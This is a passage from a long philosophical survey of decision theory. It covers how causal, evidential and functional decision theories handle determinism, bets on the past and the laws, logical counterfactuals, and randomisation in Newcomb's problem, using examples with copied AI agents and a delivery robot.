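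Suzie's bets are harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where CDT also recommends the choice that leaves people poorer. The paper reports that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even with a perfect predictor, while everyone who heard about Suzie's bets, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. The survey was informal, but people who defend a theory do not usually reject its recommendations. Suzie's case also requires only a belief in determinism, which many sensible people hold, rather than a fantastic predictor.

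The calculation goes wrong because it uses all four outcomes in the table, although Suzie knows that two of them can't happen. She would win $10 only if she took Bet 1 after the past had determined that she would take Bet 2. CDT gives this outcome the weight *p* because, on Lewis's account, a small miracle would have made it possible.

### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's second case is a bet on the laws themselves. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) gives a version in which an agent thinks a particular deterministic theory, D, is more likely true than false. The agent can endorse D by raising a hand or deny D by keeping it down. The agent gets 1 for endorsing a truth or denying a falsehood, and 0 otherwise, so endorsing D seems obviously right.

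On Lewis's account, however, CDT permits the agent to deny D. Suppose D is true and the agent endorses it. Had the agent denied D, a small miracle would have occurred, D would have been false, and the denial would have been correct. Now suppose the agent denies D, but would have been correct to endorse it. The world where the agent endorses D has the same past as ours, and D is true there, so that past and D together lead to the endorsement. Since the agent did not endorse D in our world, D must be false here, and the denial is correct. So whenever endorsing D would be correct, denying it would be correct too, and CDT cannot rate endorsing higher.

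On Dorr's account, the laws stay the same and CDT endorses D. But Williamson and Sandgren show that the problem then arises for a bet on history instead. Suppose an agent is sure of determinism, has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain exact state, and can endorse or deny that it was. If acting differently would have required a different past, CDT permits the agent to deny this, even though the agent firmly believes it. With Nolan's impossible worlds, CDT handles the laws and history well but still takes the losing bet on the past.

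| What would have been different | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws | Bet on history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws (Lewis) | Takes the sure loss | May deny what it believes | Endorses what it believes |
| The past (Dorr) | Takes the sure win | Endorses what it believes | May deny what it believes |
| Neither (Nolan) | Takes the sure loss | Endorses what it believes | Endorses what it believes |

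Elga proves that a whole class of theories faces a dilemma of this sort. These theories value an option by supposing that the agent takes it and averaging over what might then be the case. Elga pairs the bet on D with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. The agent receives a large prize if H is true, and a small one if it keeps its hand down. Since it can't affect H, CDT ought to tell it to keep its hand down and collect the small prize. The proof shows that no such theory can endorse D in the first problem and also take the small prize in the second, whatever the sizes of the prizes:

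1. The theory endorses D only if D is more likely, supposing the hand goes up, than not-D is, supposing it stays down.
2. The theory always takes the small prize only if H is no more likely, supposing the hand goes up, than it is supposing the hand stays down.
3. Suppose the hand goes up. If D is true, H must be true as well, so H is at least as likely as D.
4. Suppose the hand stays down. D and H can't both be true, so not-D is at least as likely as H.
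5. By steps 2, 3 and 4, D is no more likely with the hand up than not-D is with the hand down. This contradicts step 1.

Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds both verdicts and the general form of the theory attractive, and wishes he did not have to give one up.

The proof uses determinism only at steps 3 and 4. If D were a chancy theory that allowed both acts given any description of the past, both steps would fail. The simpler argument for denying D would fail too, because the agent could have acted otherwise without making D false. An agent that believes in a collapse theory of quantum mechanics can therefore use CDT and bet on that theory without difficulty.

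### The bet on the past with chancy laws

The bet on the past can still make trouble for causal decision theory when the laws are indeterministic. Suppose the past never settles which bet Suzie takes but always makes one of them 99% likely. Let P now be the proposition that the past made Bet 2 the likely one, and suppose Suzie initially thinks P is as likely as not. The payoffs stay the same.

If she takes Bet 1, the probability that P is true is 0.01, so evidential decision theory (EDT) values the bet at 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.89. If she takes Bet 2, the probability is 0.99, so EDT values the bet at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. CDT uses the initial probability of one half for both bets and values them at 4.5 and −4.5.

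| | Sure of determinism | Past makes one bet 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, average result for those who take it | −$1 | −$0.89 |
| Bet 2, average result for those who take it | $1 | $0.89 |
| CDT recommends | Bet 1 | Bet 1 |
| Can Bet 1 win? | No | Yes, 1 time in 100 |

Someone who takes Bet 1 is no longer certain to lose. They occasionally win $10, given the actual past and without breaking any law, so all four boxes of the table are possible. This makes the case an ordinary Newcomb problem. A causal decision theorist can defend Bet 1 with the usual argument for taking both boxes, which is that P is already true or false and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way. That argument won't convince people who already find it unconvincing in Newcomb's problem.

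With these payoffs, EDT also prefers Bet 1 if the past makes the likelier bet less than 10/11 (about 91%) likely. But *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a chancy case with a much weaker link between the past and the bet. One bet pays $3 or loses $1, and the other pays $1 or loses $3. Given the laws, anyone who takes the first bet should be only 20% confident of winning it, and anyone who takes the second should be 80% confident. On average, those who take the first bet lose 20 cents and those who take the second gain 20 cents. CDT still recommends the first, because it pays $2 more whatever the past was like.

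The paper concludes that CDT "still recommends betting against the laws of nature", so giving up determinism doesn't avoid the problem. This overstates the similarity to the deterministic case. Someone who takes the first bet is betting on something unlikely but lawful, and wins one time in five. The paper's best evidence against CDT was that even its defenders would not take a bet they were certain to lose, and a chancy bet is not a certain loss. The case still gives those who already side with EDT on Newcomb's problem a good reason to doubt CDT.

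Certainty can also arise without determinism. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, mention an oracle or time traveller who tells someone they will die in tomorrow's battle. If the message is certain to be true, planning for survival looks as pointless as trying to break the laws, even if the outcome of the battle depends on chance. They leave open what an agent should do in such cases, and note that foreknowledge of chancy events raises separate problems for CDT.

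Williamson and Sandgren describe a bet that isn't about the laws. It costs $10 if the agent actually takes it and would pay $100 if the agent actually does not. If the agent is 90% confident that it won't bet, and treats what it actually does as already settled, then betting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89 by CDT's formula, although everyone who bets loses $10. A causal decision theorist has an easier reply here than in Suzie's case, since the agent can obviously affect whether it bets. The example is mainly a problem for those who accept Williamson and Sandgren's other repair for the bet on the laws, which is to read it as a bet on whether D is true in the actual world, whatever would have been true if the agent had chosen differently.

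### Is it a decision at all?

Some causal decision theorists say that CDT gives Suzie no advice because she has no decision to make. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case cannot consistently think that both acts are open to it. Sandgren and Williamson object that this reasoning would apply to every choice in a deterministic world, including whether to carry an umbrella.

James Joyce has a more careful version. An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella can describe the relevant possibilities as rain and no rain, without mentioning what it is determined to do. Relative to that description, it has a choice. Suzie can't describe her situation this way, because her winnings depend on what the past has determined. According to Joyce, whatever she does, she could not have done otherwise, so she could not have done better.

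Kment applies this reasoning to another bet, offered to an agent who is almost sure that determinism is true. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. If the agent has no real decision under determinism, it should consider only the case where determinism is false, and so bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. Joyce may not accept this extension, but the case shows that an agent can't set determinism aside when a lot of money depends on whether it is true.

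Sandgren and Williamson's own counterexample has three acts and three possible pasts. Each past rules out one act and leaves the agent a choice between the other two.

| | Past rules out A | Past rules out B | Past rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the agent is confident that the past rules out A, CDT recommends A because of its payoff of 100, which nobody can ever collect. Taking either B or C always yields 10. An adviser could clearly give the agent good advice, so it is a mistake to call the case a non-decision.

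### Leaving out what cannot happen

Sandgren and Williamson's solution lets the agent ignore outcomes it knows would break the laws. For each act, the agent sets aside the possible pasts that rule the act out, rescales the probabilities of the others so they add up to 1, and applies CDT as usual. In the table above, A is worth 0, while B and C are each worth 10. In Suzie's case, P is false in the only past left for Bet 1, so that bet is worth −$1. P is true in the only past left for Bet 2, so that bet is worth $1 and she takes it. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, no outcome would break a law, so the agent still takes both boxes.

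One could object that this is really EDT, because it drops the cases that the act is evidence against. They reply that the agent ignores an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because of the act's value as evidence. The two reasons differ in the chancy bet, where taking Bet 1 is very strong evidence that it will lose, but winning would break no law. An agent that ignores only what it knows to be unlawful takes Bet 1, contrary to EDT. However, they take no position on this case and leave chancy laws of this kind for future work.

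Kment finds a case that the proposal gets wrong. Yesterday, someone tossed a coin that had a 40% chance of landing heads. An agent certain of determinism can raise an arm or keep it down. Raising it wins $1 if the past determines that either the arm stays down or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if the past determines both that the arm stays down and that the coin landed tails. The agent therefore has a 40% chance of winning if it raises the arm, since the coin must then have landed heads, and a 60% chance if it keeps the arm down, so it should keep the arm down. But each act could lead to a win or a loss without violating the laws, so, as Kment reads the proposal, an agent following it has no outcome to ignore and raises its arm.

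The proposal also needs an addition to handle the bet on the laws, because the agent doesn't know which act D determines and so can't rule out any outcome. Williamson and Sandgren's paper adds either impossible worlds or the reading about the actual laws. Their two repairs work together. If a physicist told the agent that D determines that it will not endorse D, the agent would ignore the outcome in which it correctly endorses D, and would deny D. Kment objects that the bets on the past and on the laws look like one problem and should have one solution.

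### Mixing the two theories

Kment offers such a solution, in which an agent evaluating an act should assume that the past, the laws and everything else outside its influence are compatible with that act. The agent then agrees with EDT if it is certain that these facts settle what it does, and with CDT if it is certain that they leave every option open. If it is unsure, it mixes the EDT and CDT values in proportions that depend on how confident it is.

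This gives the right answer in Suzie's case. It also means that an agent that is sure of determinism should take one box in Newcomb's problem, which most causal decision theorists would reject. Kment replies that their usual argument for taking both boxes also favours Bet 1 in Suzie's case, so that argument must be flawed.

Two other replies keep more of the traditional theory. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco objects to the assumption in Elga's proof that the agent brings the same probabilities to both problems. In Fusco's example, a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that the agent would go there. An agent that is 75% confident of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. As it leans further towards staying, it becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken,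 so staying looks even better. In a Newcomb problem with the same two towns, the agent might start with the same probabilities but end up confident that it will go to Secaucus. Changing the prizes can therefore change what an agent expects to do, and so the probabilities it ends up using.

If Elga's two problems come up separately, this blocks the proof. If they come up together, Fusco says, the agent faces a third problem with the combined prizes, and CDT has no prior commitment about that one. But the reply doesn't work in Suzie's case. On CDT, Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of *p*, so changes in her probabilities while she deliberates make no difference.

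McNamara thinks the trouble comes from ignoring context. Suppose Fred was standing on the edge of a roof with no net below and then stepped back. One person says that if he had jumped, he would have died. Another says that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both can be right, because they hold different things fixed. McNamara develops a version of CDT that accounts for this and argues that it handles both of Ahmed's cases. Elga had suggested that the agent could hold the laws fixed in some decisions and the past in others, but warned that it is hard to say which to hold fixed when a choice combines both kinds of bet. McNamara assumes that the agent is certain of determinism and leaves chancy laws to later work.

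A defender of CDT could also deny that the past is outside Suzie's influence. If a cause is whatever an agent could use to control something else, then her choice may count as a cause of the distant past. *Causal Decision Theory is false* discusses this theory of causation, which also implies backwards causation in some experiments on entangled particles. The theory would rescue CDT, but under determinism it would mean that every act influences all the past events that led to it, which is a lot to accept just to win a dollar.

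### How sure of determinism must an agent be?

Few people are certain of determinism, so it matters how much credence, or degree of belief, in it is enough to cause trouble. Building on an argument by Toby Solomon, Elga argues that if an agent's credence in a particular deterministic theory D is above one half, it can't hold both D and the past fixed when it supposes that it performs each act.

The proof reuses the earlier steps. If supposing either act leaves the credences in D and H unchanged, then the credence in H is at least as high as the credence in D (step 3) and at most 1 minus the credence in D (step 4). Both can be true only if the credence in D is at most one half. The limit is that high only when the credence in H is also one half. If the agent is 90% confident in H, for example, it can hold both credences fixed only if its credence in D is at most 10%. An agent that thinks Bohm's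 theory is more likely true than false is over the limit whatever its credence in H. Williamson and Sandgren report that Solomon takes deliberation to require rejecting determinism, at least while deciding.

Elga's limit shows when the conflict arises but not what the agent should do about it. Sandgren and Williamson consider an agent that is 99% confident that each of the impossible-looking outcomes in the bet on the past would break the laws. They describe three standards it could use:

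- If it ignores only outcomes that it is certain would break the laws, it takes Bet 1, as in an ordinary Newcomb problem.
- If it ignores outcomes that it is sufficiently confident would break the laws, it may take Bet 2, but any exact threshold looks arbitrary.
- If it ignores outcomes that it knows would break the laws, the answer depends on what counts as knowledge.

They do not choose between these standards, and say that they have no firm intuitions about the case.

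Suppose that in the chancy version of Suzie's bets, she thinks determinism may be true, in which case the past makes one of the bets certain instead of 99% likely. On Kment's theory, she should take Bet 1 if her credence in determinism is below 90%, and Bet 2 if it is above. At exactly 90%, she has to set aside half of that credence when she evaluates Bet 1, because the past rules out Bet 1 in half of the deterministic cases. This leaves 45% for determinism and 10% for chance, so the weights are 9/11 and 2/11. Bet 1 is then worth 9/11 × (−1) + 2/11 × 4.5 = 0, and Bet 2 is also worth 0.

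In Newcomb's problem, a much lower credence in determinism is enough. Kment considers a predictor that is right 99% of the time and an agent that initially thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If the agent is certain that its choice is open, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If it is certain of determinism, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. The second difference is so much larger that, with the same weighting, a credence in determinism of about 0.2% is enough to make taking one box the better choice. An agent following Kment's theory would therefore take both boxes only if it were almost certain that determinism is false.

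These values change gradually as the agent becomes more confident of determinism, but they jump when the laws go from slightly chancy to deterministic. If the agent is certain that the past and the laws give one of the acts a chance of 0.9999, it should take both boxes. If it is certain that they determine its act, it should take only one box. Kment accepts this jump and argues that it is less surprising than it looks, because the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is possible. With a chance of 0.9999, both acts are possible, so this assumption adds no information. Under determinism, only one act is possible, so assuming that an act is possible means assuming that the past and the laws determine it, which indicates what the predictor probably did.

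This explains the jump, but it is still hard to accept in practice. Bohm's theory is deterministic, while a collapse theory could leave every act at least a tiny chance of going the other way. A robot that believed Bohm's theory would take one box and a robot that believed the collapse theory would take both, even if the two robots had seen the same predictor make the same forecasts and agreed about the result of every experiment they could perform.

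## Does logical decision theory need a deterministic agent?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), those two robots should make the same choice. If the predictor made its forecasts by working through the program that both robots run, both should take one box, whichever theory of physics is true.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. Like other logical decision theories, FDT considers the consequences of that output wherever anything computes the function. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent in effect computes it too.

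Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display knows what the other shows, although neither calculator affects the other. Both displays depend on the same sum, which they call subjunctive dependence. Even if both calculators are pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

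FDT differs from evidential decision theory (EDT) in counting the first kind of link but not the second. In a standard example, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, at least in its simple form, an agent should not smoke, because smokers tend to have the lesion. Under FDT, the agent should smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on anyone's decision function. FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

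### Changing the act or changing the function

Causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT can use the same method for constructing counterfactuals. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes it for CDT. The agent's model of the world is a set of equations, one for each variable. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, the agent deletes that variable's equation, puts the value into all the others and recalculates. Writing this operation as "do", the two theories choose the action *a* with the highest value of:

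```
CDT:   E[ V | do(Act = a) ]
FDT:   E[ V | do(F(x) = a) ]
```

*V* is how much the agent values the outcome, *E* is the expected value, *F* is the agent's decision function, and *x* is what the agent has observed. CDT changes a physical act, whereas FDT changes the output of a function.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. To compare options, a CDT agent supposes a change only in its act, while an FDT agent supposes a change in the output of its decision function. That change alters the act and, 99% of the time, the prediction too, so FDT favours taking one box.

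This model treats the predictor's error as a random variable, so the calculation is the same whether the error comes from a quantum event or a badly copied note. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their results still hold with more randomness, for example if the agent's disposition is a strong but imperfect guide to its act. They write that nondeterminism in the agent weakens the link between act and prediction but doesn't eliminate it.

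The difficulty for FDT is that the deleted equation gives the value of *F(x)*, which is a mathematical fact. An agent's act could differ from what its program returned, because a hand can slip, but supposing a different value for *F(x)* requires a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

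They consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, but in Newcomb's problem this requires the same impossible supposition. The predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses, so to keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent would have to imagine the predictor concluding that this function behaves like the substitute.

They use determinism to answer another objection, that nobody can control a mathematical function. A deterministic agent can physically take only one action, so evaluating its alternatives with CDT also requires imagining something that can't happen. They argue that any principled objection to FDT's kind of control would count equally against CDT's.

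This is a good reply in a deterministic world, but indeterminism weakens it. A causal decision theorist could then say that the other act was physically possible, while the function's other output remains impossible. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the possible futures in which a reliable robot departs from its program are mostly hardware failures, and a robot following CDT isn't supposed to imagine those.

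### Twins whose hands slip

The case for FDT is easiest to see with perfect copies. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system and an exact copy of it, far apart and receiving identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Under CDT, each should take the $1,000, since neither can affect what the other does. Carlsmith finds this crazy, because the two will certainly make the same choice, just as whatever one writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's. The only available outcomes are therefore $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each.

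The example doesn't require deterministic physics. Carlsmith points out that the copies could be programs in a deterministic simulation, which could run on a computer in an indeterministic world. He also doubts that the copies need to be perfect. With small copying errors or some randomness in the environment, the copies may write different words, but their choices between the two buttons will probably still be strongly correlated.

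An example with made-up numbers shows how much the noise matters. Two twins run the same program, which returns "cooperate" or "defect". They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each twin independently slips with probability *e* and does the opposite of what the program returned.

Let *p* be the probability that a twin actually cooperates, which is the same for both. Each twin's expected payoff is

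`3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²`

If the program returns "cooperate", *p* is 1 − *e*, and the payoff is 3 − *e* − *e*². If it returns "defect", *p* is *e*, and the payoff is 1 + 3*e* − *e*². "Cooperate" is therefore better by 2 − 4*e*, or 2(1 − 2*e*).

| Chance of a slip | Program returns "cooperate" | Program returns "defect" | Advantage of "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
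| 10% | 2.89 | 1.29 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 2.69 | 1.69 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The advantage shrinks steadily, and nothing special happens when *e* first rises above zero and the twins stop being deterministic. At 50%, the program has no influence on what either twin does, so its output doesn't matter. (Above 50%, the program should return "defect", because the twins' hands will then usually cooperate.)

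CDT's preference for defecting shrinks at the same rate. Suppose a CDT agent thinks its twin will cooperate with probability *q*. Defecting gains it 2 if the twin cooperates and 1 if the twin defects, or 1 + *q* on average. Returning "defect" instead of "cooperate" raises its probability of defecting by 1 − 2*e*, so the expected gain is (1 − 2*e*)(1 + *q*). The two theories therefore disagree whenever noise is below 50%.

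Noise doesn't settle the disagreement, because the noisy problem contains the deterministic one. A hand that slips 10% of the time behaves like one that follows the program 80% of the time and a fair coin the rest. When the twin's hand follows the coin, the agent does better to defect on both theories. The theories differ only on the other 80% of cases, where the twin's hand follows the program and chance plays no part in what the twin does.

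Noise can still change what FDT recommends. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The agent's expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting. If the opponent copied the agent less than 75% of the time, defecting would be better. Only the opponent's choice is noisy, so every mismatch hurts an agent that cooperates and helps one that defects. To calculate these payoffs, an FDT agent still has to know how the opponent's choice would change with its own.

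An equally strong correlation may come from something other than a shared computation. If a predictor is right 80% of the time because it knows people's ages and home towns, its forecasts may not depend on their decision functions. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes. So FDT doesn't require a deterministic agent, but it recommends taking one box only if the prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

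Carlsmith notes that the sense of controlling a twin is strongest when the twin copies every whim. If each twin chose by spinning around with its eyes closed, even small differences between them might soon lead to different choices. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices match when real money is at stake. The twins can share the reasoning that determines their choice in a simple game without being alike in every other way, just as two people might both see that they should cooperate but draw different pictures.

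### When the function returns a probability

In the illustration, chance only interferes with the program, but an agent may also use chance deliberately. Its function can return a probability, and a random device then uses that probability to choose the action. With the payoffs above, the best value of *p* is 1, so the twins gain nothing by randomizing. If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, however, the expected payoff becomes 1 + 5*p* − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is 5/6. Each twin then averages about 3.08, slightly more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. The random devices must be independent for this to work, because if they always agreed, the twins would always choose the same action and neither could defect alone.

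Comparing 5/6 with any other output still takes a logical counterfactual, and the Löb argument about randomised policies applies here too.

Ordinary counterfactuals about random programs are much easier than the ones FDT needs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats a language model as a function that turns a prompt into a probability distribution, from which the model draws its output. To find out what the model might have written in response to a different prompt, one runs it on that prompt. Randomness allows several possible answers instead of one, but the counterfactual means the same thing as it does for a deterministic model. This counterfactual changes the function's input, whereas FDT has to change the output while keeping the input the same.

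A function can also return a whole policy, which says what to do in every situation. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* defines FDT this way:

`Q(s) = (the policy π with the highest Σ_o U(o) × P(Q = π ▷ o)) applied to s`

*Q* is the agent's whole decision algorithm, *s* is its sensory input, and the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, each with value *U(o)*. The triangle means "if, as a matter of logic, *Q* returned this policy, the outcome would be *o*". Arbital points out that it is logically impossible for *Q* to return any policy except one, and that nobody has a general algorithm for evaluating the triangle.

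Thinking about policies matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Under CDT and EDT, an agent who sees the million should take both boxes. Under FDT, the agent should leave the $1,000, because the predictor used the agent's decision function to decide whether to fill the second box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas give an expected payoff of $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it.

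Many people find this advice hard to accept because the agent can see the money. Kocurek counts the advice among FDT's main problems. But the predictor in this calculation is fallible and its errors may be pure chance, so the disagreement isn't about determinism.

### Can an agent avoid logical counterfactuals?

Kocurek argues that FDT needs impossible suppositions only if the agent is certain which function it uses. Someone else could have been the winner of the race, even though the person who won could not have been a different person. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know its own function can suppose that "my decision function, whichever it is" returns "right", without contradicting any mathematics. Kocurek thinks such suppositions are enough for FDT's usual recommendations, and that most people are uncertain in this way most of the time. But the argument doesn't cover an AI that knows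 its own source code, such as the delivery robot. Whether FDT needs impossible suppositions therefore depends on how well the agent knows its program, which a robot can know perfectly even in an indeterministic world.

According to a more radical proposal, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While the agent deliberates, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals to work out what follows from each action. Once it knows its choice, the conditionals about other actions are all trivially true and no longer useful. The alternatives exist only because the agent hasn't finished thinking, so the proposal works equally well whether physics is deterministic or chancy.

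*Decisions are not about changing the world* takes the related view that an agent finds out which world it lives in by deciding. It says that quantum mechanics limits how accurate the agent's model of that world can be, but otherwise has no bearing on the perception of free will.

Counterfactual nonrealism makes it hard to judge another agent's decision. An engineer who has already run the robot's program knows that it goes left, so the engineer's conditionals about going right are trivial, and the engineer seems unable to say that the robot chose badly. The agent also faces spurious proofs again, and if it uses the chicken rule to block them, it fails the Troll Bridge problem. One suggested improvement is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them as ratios. This gives the agent a value for an action it is certain not to take, but the agent still needs a reason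 to think that value is right.

### If the program had been different

Another proposal is that an agent's source code depends on its policy. Suppose the robot reads its code, finds program A and goes left. On this view, if it had gone right, its program would not have been A, and it would have read a different program, say B. We therefore don't have to imagine A returning "right". The chicken rule also becomes unnecessary, because a proof that A returns "left" shows only that a robot that goes right isn't running A.

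A sceptic can object that this merely moves the problem. If the program had been different, the engineers must have written something different, and something must have made them do so. Defenders accept that earlier events would also have to differ, and say that these changes trace back to different initial conditions, laws or random events.

Physical indeterminism helps this proposal more than any of the others. In a deterministic world, the agent has to suppose that either the laws or the whole past were different, and Lewis and Dorr disagree about which. In an indeterministic world, it might only have to suppose that things were different from some recent event onward. If an engineer had used a quantum coin to choose between programs A and B, there would be a possible world with the same laws and the same history up to the toss in which the robot runs B. But most programs aren't chosen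 this way, and even when one is, the toss may have affected other things too.

The more serious objection is that a world with a different program may also differ in ways unrelated to the action's merits. Suppose the robot has taken the left road for years and always earned 10. A program that would go right after this experience is most likely to exist in an unusual world, perhaps one where the right-hand road yields 100. If the robot uses that world to evaluate going right, it will go right and earn less than it predicted.

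To make the objection more precise, suppose some programs go right whenever they have done so on less than one turn in *N*. If one such program in ten belongs to an unusually rich world, then by about *N* = 10 the robot is likely to find one whose world looks better than its own. It might then copy that program whenever its share of left turns rises above 90%, and so never learn to always go left.

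Defenders reply that logical counterfactuals are stranger, because the robot has to suppose that a program which always picks the best road picks the worse one. They find it more natural to suppose that a robot which goes right isn't a perfect optimiser, or wants something else. They concede that their proposal will probably have a lot in common with EDT, and this similarity seems to be its main weakness. An agent that expects a richer world if it goes right makes the same kind of mistake as one that expects damaged circuits if it takes the $10 bill.

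The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study reason in a similar way. When such an agent considers an action that its policy never takes, it infers that it is in a different universe from the actual one. Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response under this reasoning, and show that mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

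In a more cautious version, the robot imagines a program identical to A except that it goes right at this fork. This keeps the rest of the world the same, but if a predictor has studied A, the robot has to decide whether to change the predictor's copy too. Yudkowsky and Soares ran into the same difficulty when they tried substituting another function.

### Forgetting enough to have a choice

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong suggests that an agent should forget facts about itself until more than one action is consistent with what it still knows. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets everything except that it takes the five with some unknown probability *r* and the ten otherwise. It can then compare the strategies, which pay 10 − 5*r* on average, and see that always taking the ten (*r* = 0) is best. It doesn't have to explore or suppose that a program returns the wrong output.

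In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, the agent also has to forget that it has seen the million. Two stories are then consistent. In one, the agent leaves the $1,000 and gets $1,000,000. In the other, it takes both boxes, finds the second one empty and gets $1,000. Leong notes that an agent that would take both boxes can never face two full ones. To predict what it would do if it did, the predictor has to simulate its response to an input that represents an impossible situation.

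An agent can also forget too much. Suppose that after leaving the $1,000, the agent chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and that after taking both boxes, it chooses between nothing and $10 million. If it has forgotten that it prefers more money, it can't evaluate either first choice. Leong solves this by treating all three choices as a single policy. However, Leong presents the method as informal and leaves open how to find the right information to erase in general.

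Leong motivates the method with determinism, arguing that only one decision is possible if the agent and its environment are fully specified. But the agent also has to forget things in an indeterministic world. If a cosmic ray might make the robot go right, both roads are consistent with everything it knows even before it forgets anything, but it goes right only if its circuits are damaged. To find a useful alternative, the robot still has to forget what its program returns.

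### What else would change?

All these approaches need a rule for what changes with the program's output and what stays the same, and researchers have not agreed on one. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question by assuming that the agent already has a graph of which things depend on which. They say that working out this graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) also bases FDT on subjunctive dependence, and Kocurek reports that Levinstein and Soares too think the theory needs a more developed account of impossible suppositions.

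Kocurek is more optimistic and lists several accounts. Some add impossible worlds to the possible worlds, some add mathematical facts to causal models, and some reinterpret the words in the supposition so that it no longer describes anything impossible. Kocurek also suggests that an AI might learn which dependencies to use by finding out which serve it well, but leaves open which solution is best and doubts that one similarity ordering or one graph will work in every case.

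Suppose the delivery robot's program returns "cooperate" in a prisoner's dilemma, and the robot considers what would happen if it returned "defect". An exact copy would clearly defect too. Soares and Fallenstein think the effect is also clear for a program written to copy the robot's choice 80% of the time. They ask whether the robot could recognise a copy written in another programming language or deliberately obscured, and what would happen to programs that correlate with its own without referring to it. According to Arbital, it isn't clear that timeless decision theory, an earlier logical decision theory, can handle anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

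Now suppose the robot's opponent is a rival company's program that reaches the same conclusions as the robot by a different method. The robot should cooperate if the program's output would change along with its own, and defect otherwise. Adding quantum noise to the program would make its choices harder to predict, but the robot would still need someone to tell it whether those choices depend on its own.

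## Does it matter whether a coin is quantum, pseudo-random or logical?

An agent may want to be hard to predict when somebody will act on a forecast of its choice. It can then let a coin decide, so that the forecaster has to predict the coin too. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a participant could take one box on heads and both on tails. Most descriptions of the problem don't specify what the predictor would do in that case.

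According to Neal, Robert Nozick made it a rule in an endnote to his 1969 paper that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises, so randomising never earns more than taking both boxes. Neal thinks nothing justifies this rule, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

However, Nozick's rule closes a loophole. Let *p* be the probability that a participant takes one box. Suppose instead that the predictor knows *p* but can't foresee how the coin will land, and fills the box whenever *p* is above one half. A participant who sets *p* at 0.51 then gets the million every time and still takes both boxes 49% of the time, for an average of $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 for always taking one box.

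Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will, suggests a rule that closes the loophole without a penalty. The predictor fills the box with the same probability *p*, as in the version of the problem that Bell and colleagues studied. The participant's average payoff is then

`1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)`

Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore sets *p* at 1, while causal decision theory (CDT), which treats the probability that the box is full as fixed, sets it at 0. They disagree just as they did without the coin, and Aaronson concludes that randomness doesn't change the nature of the paradox.

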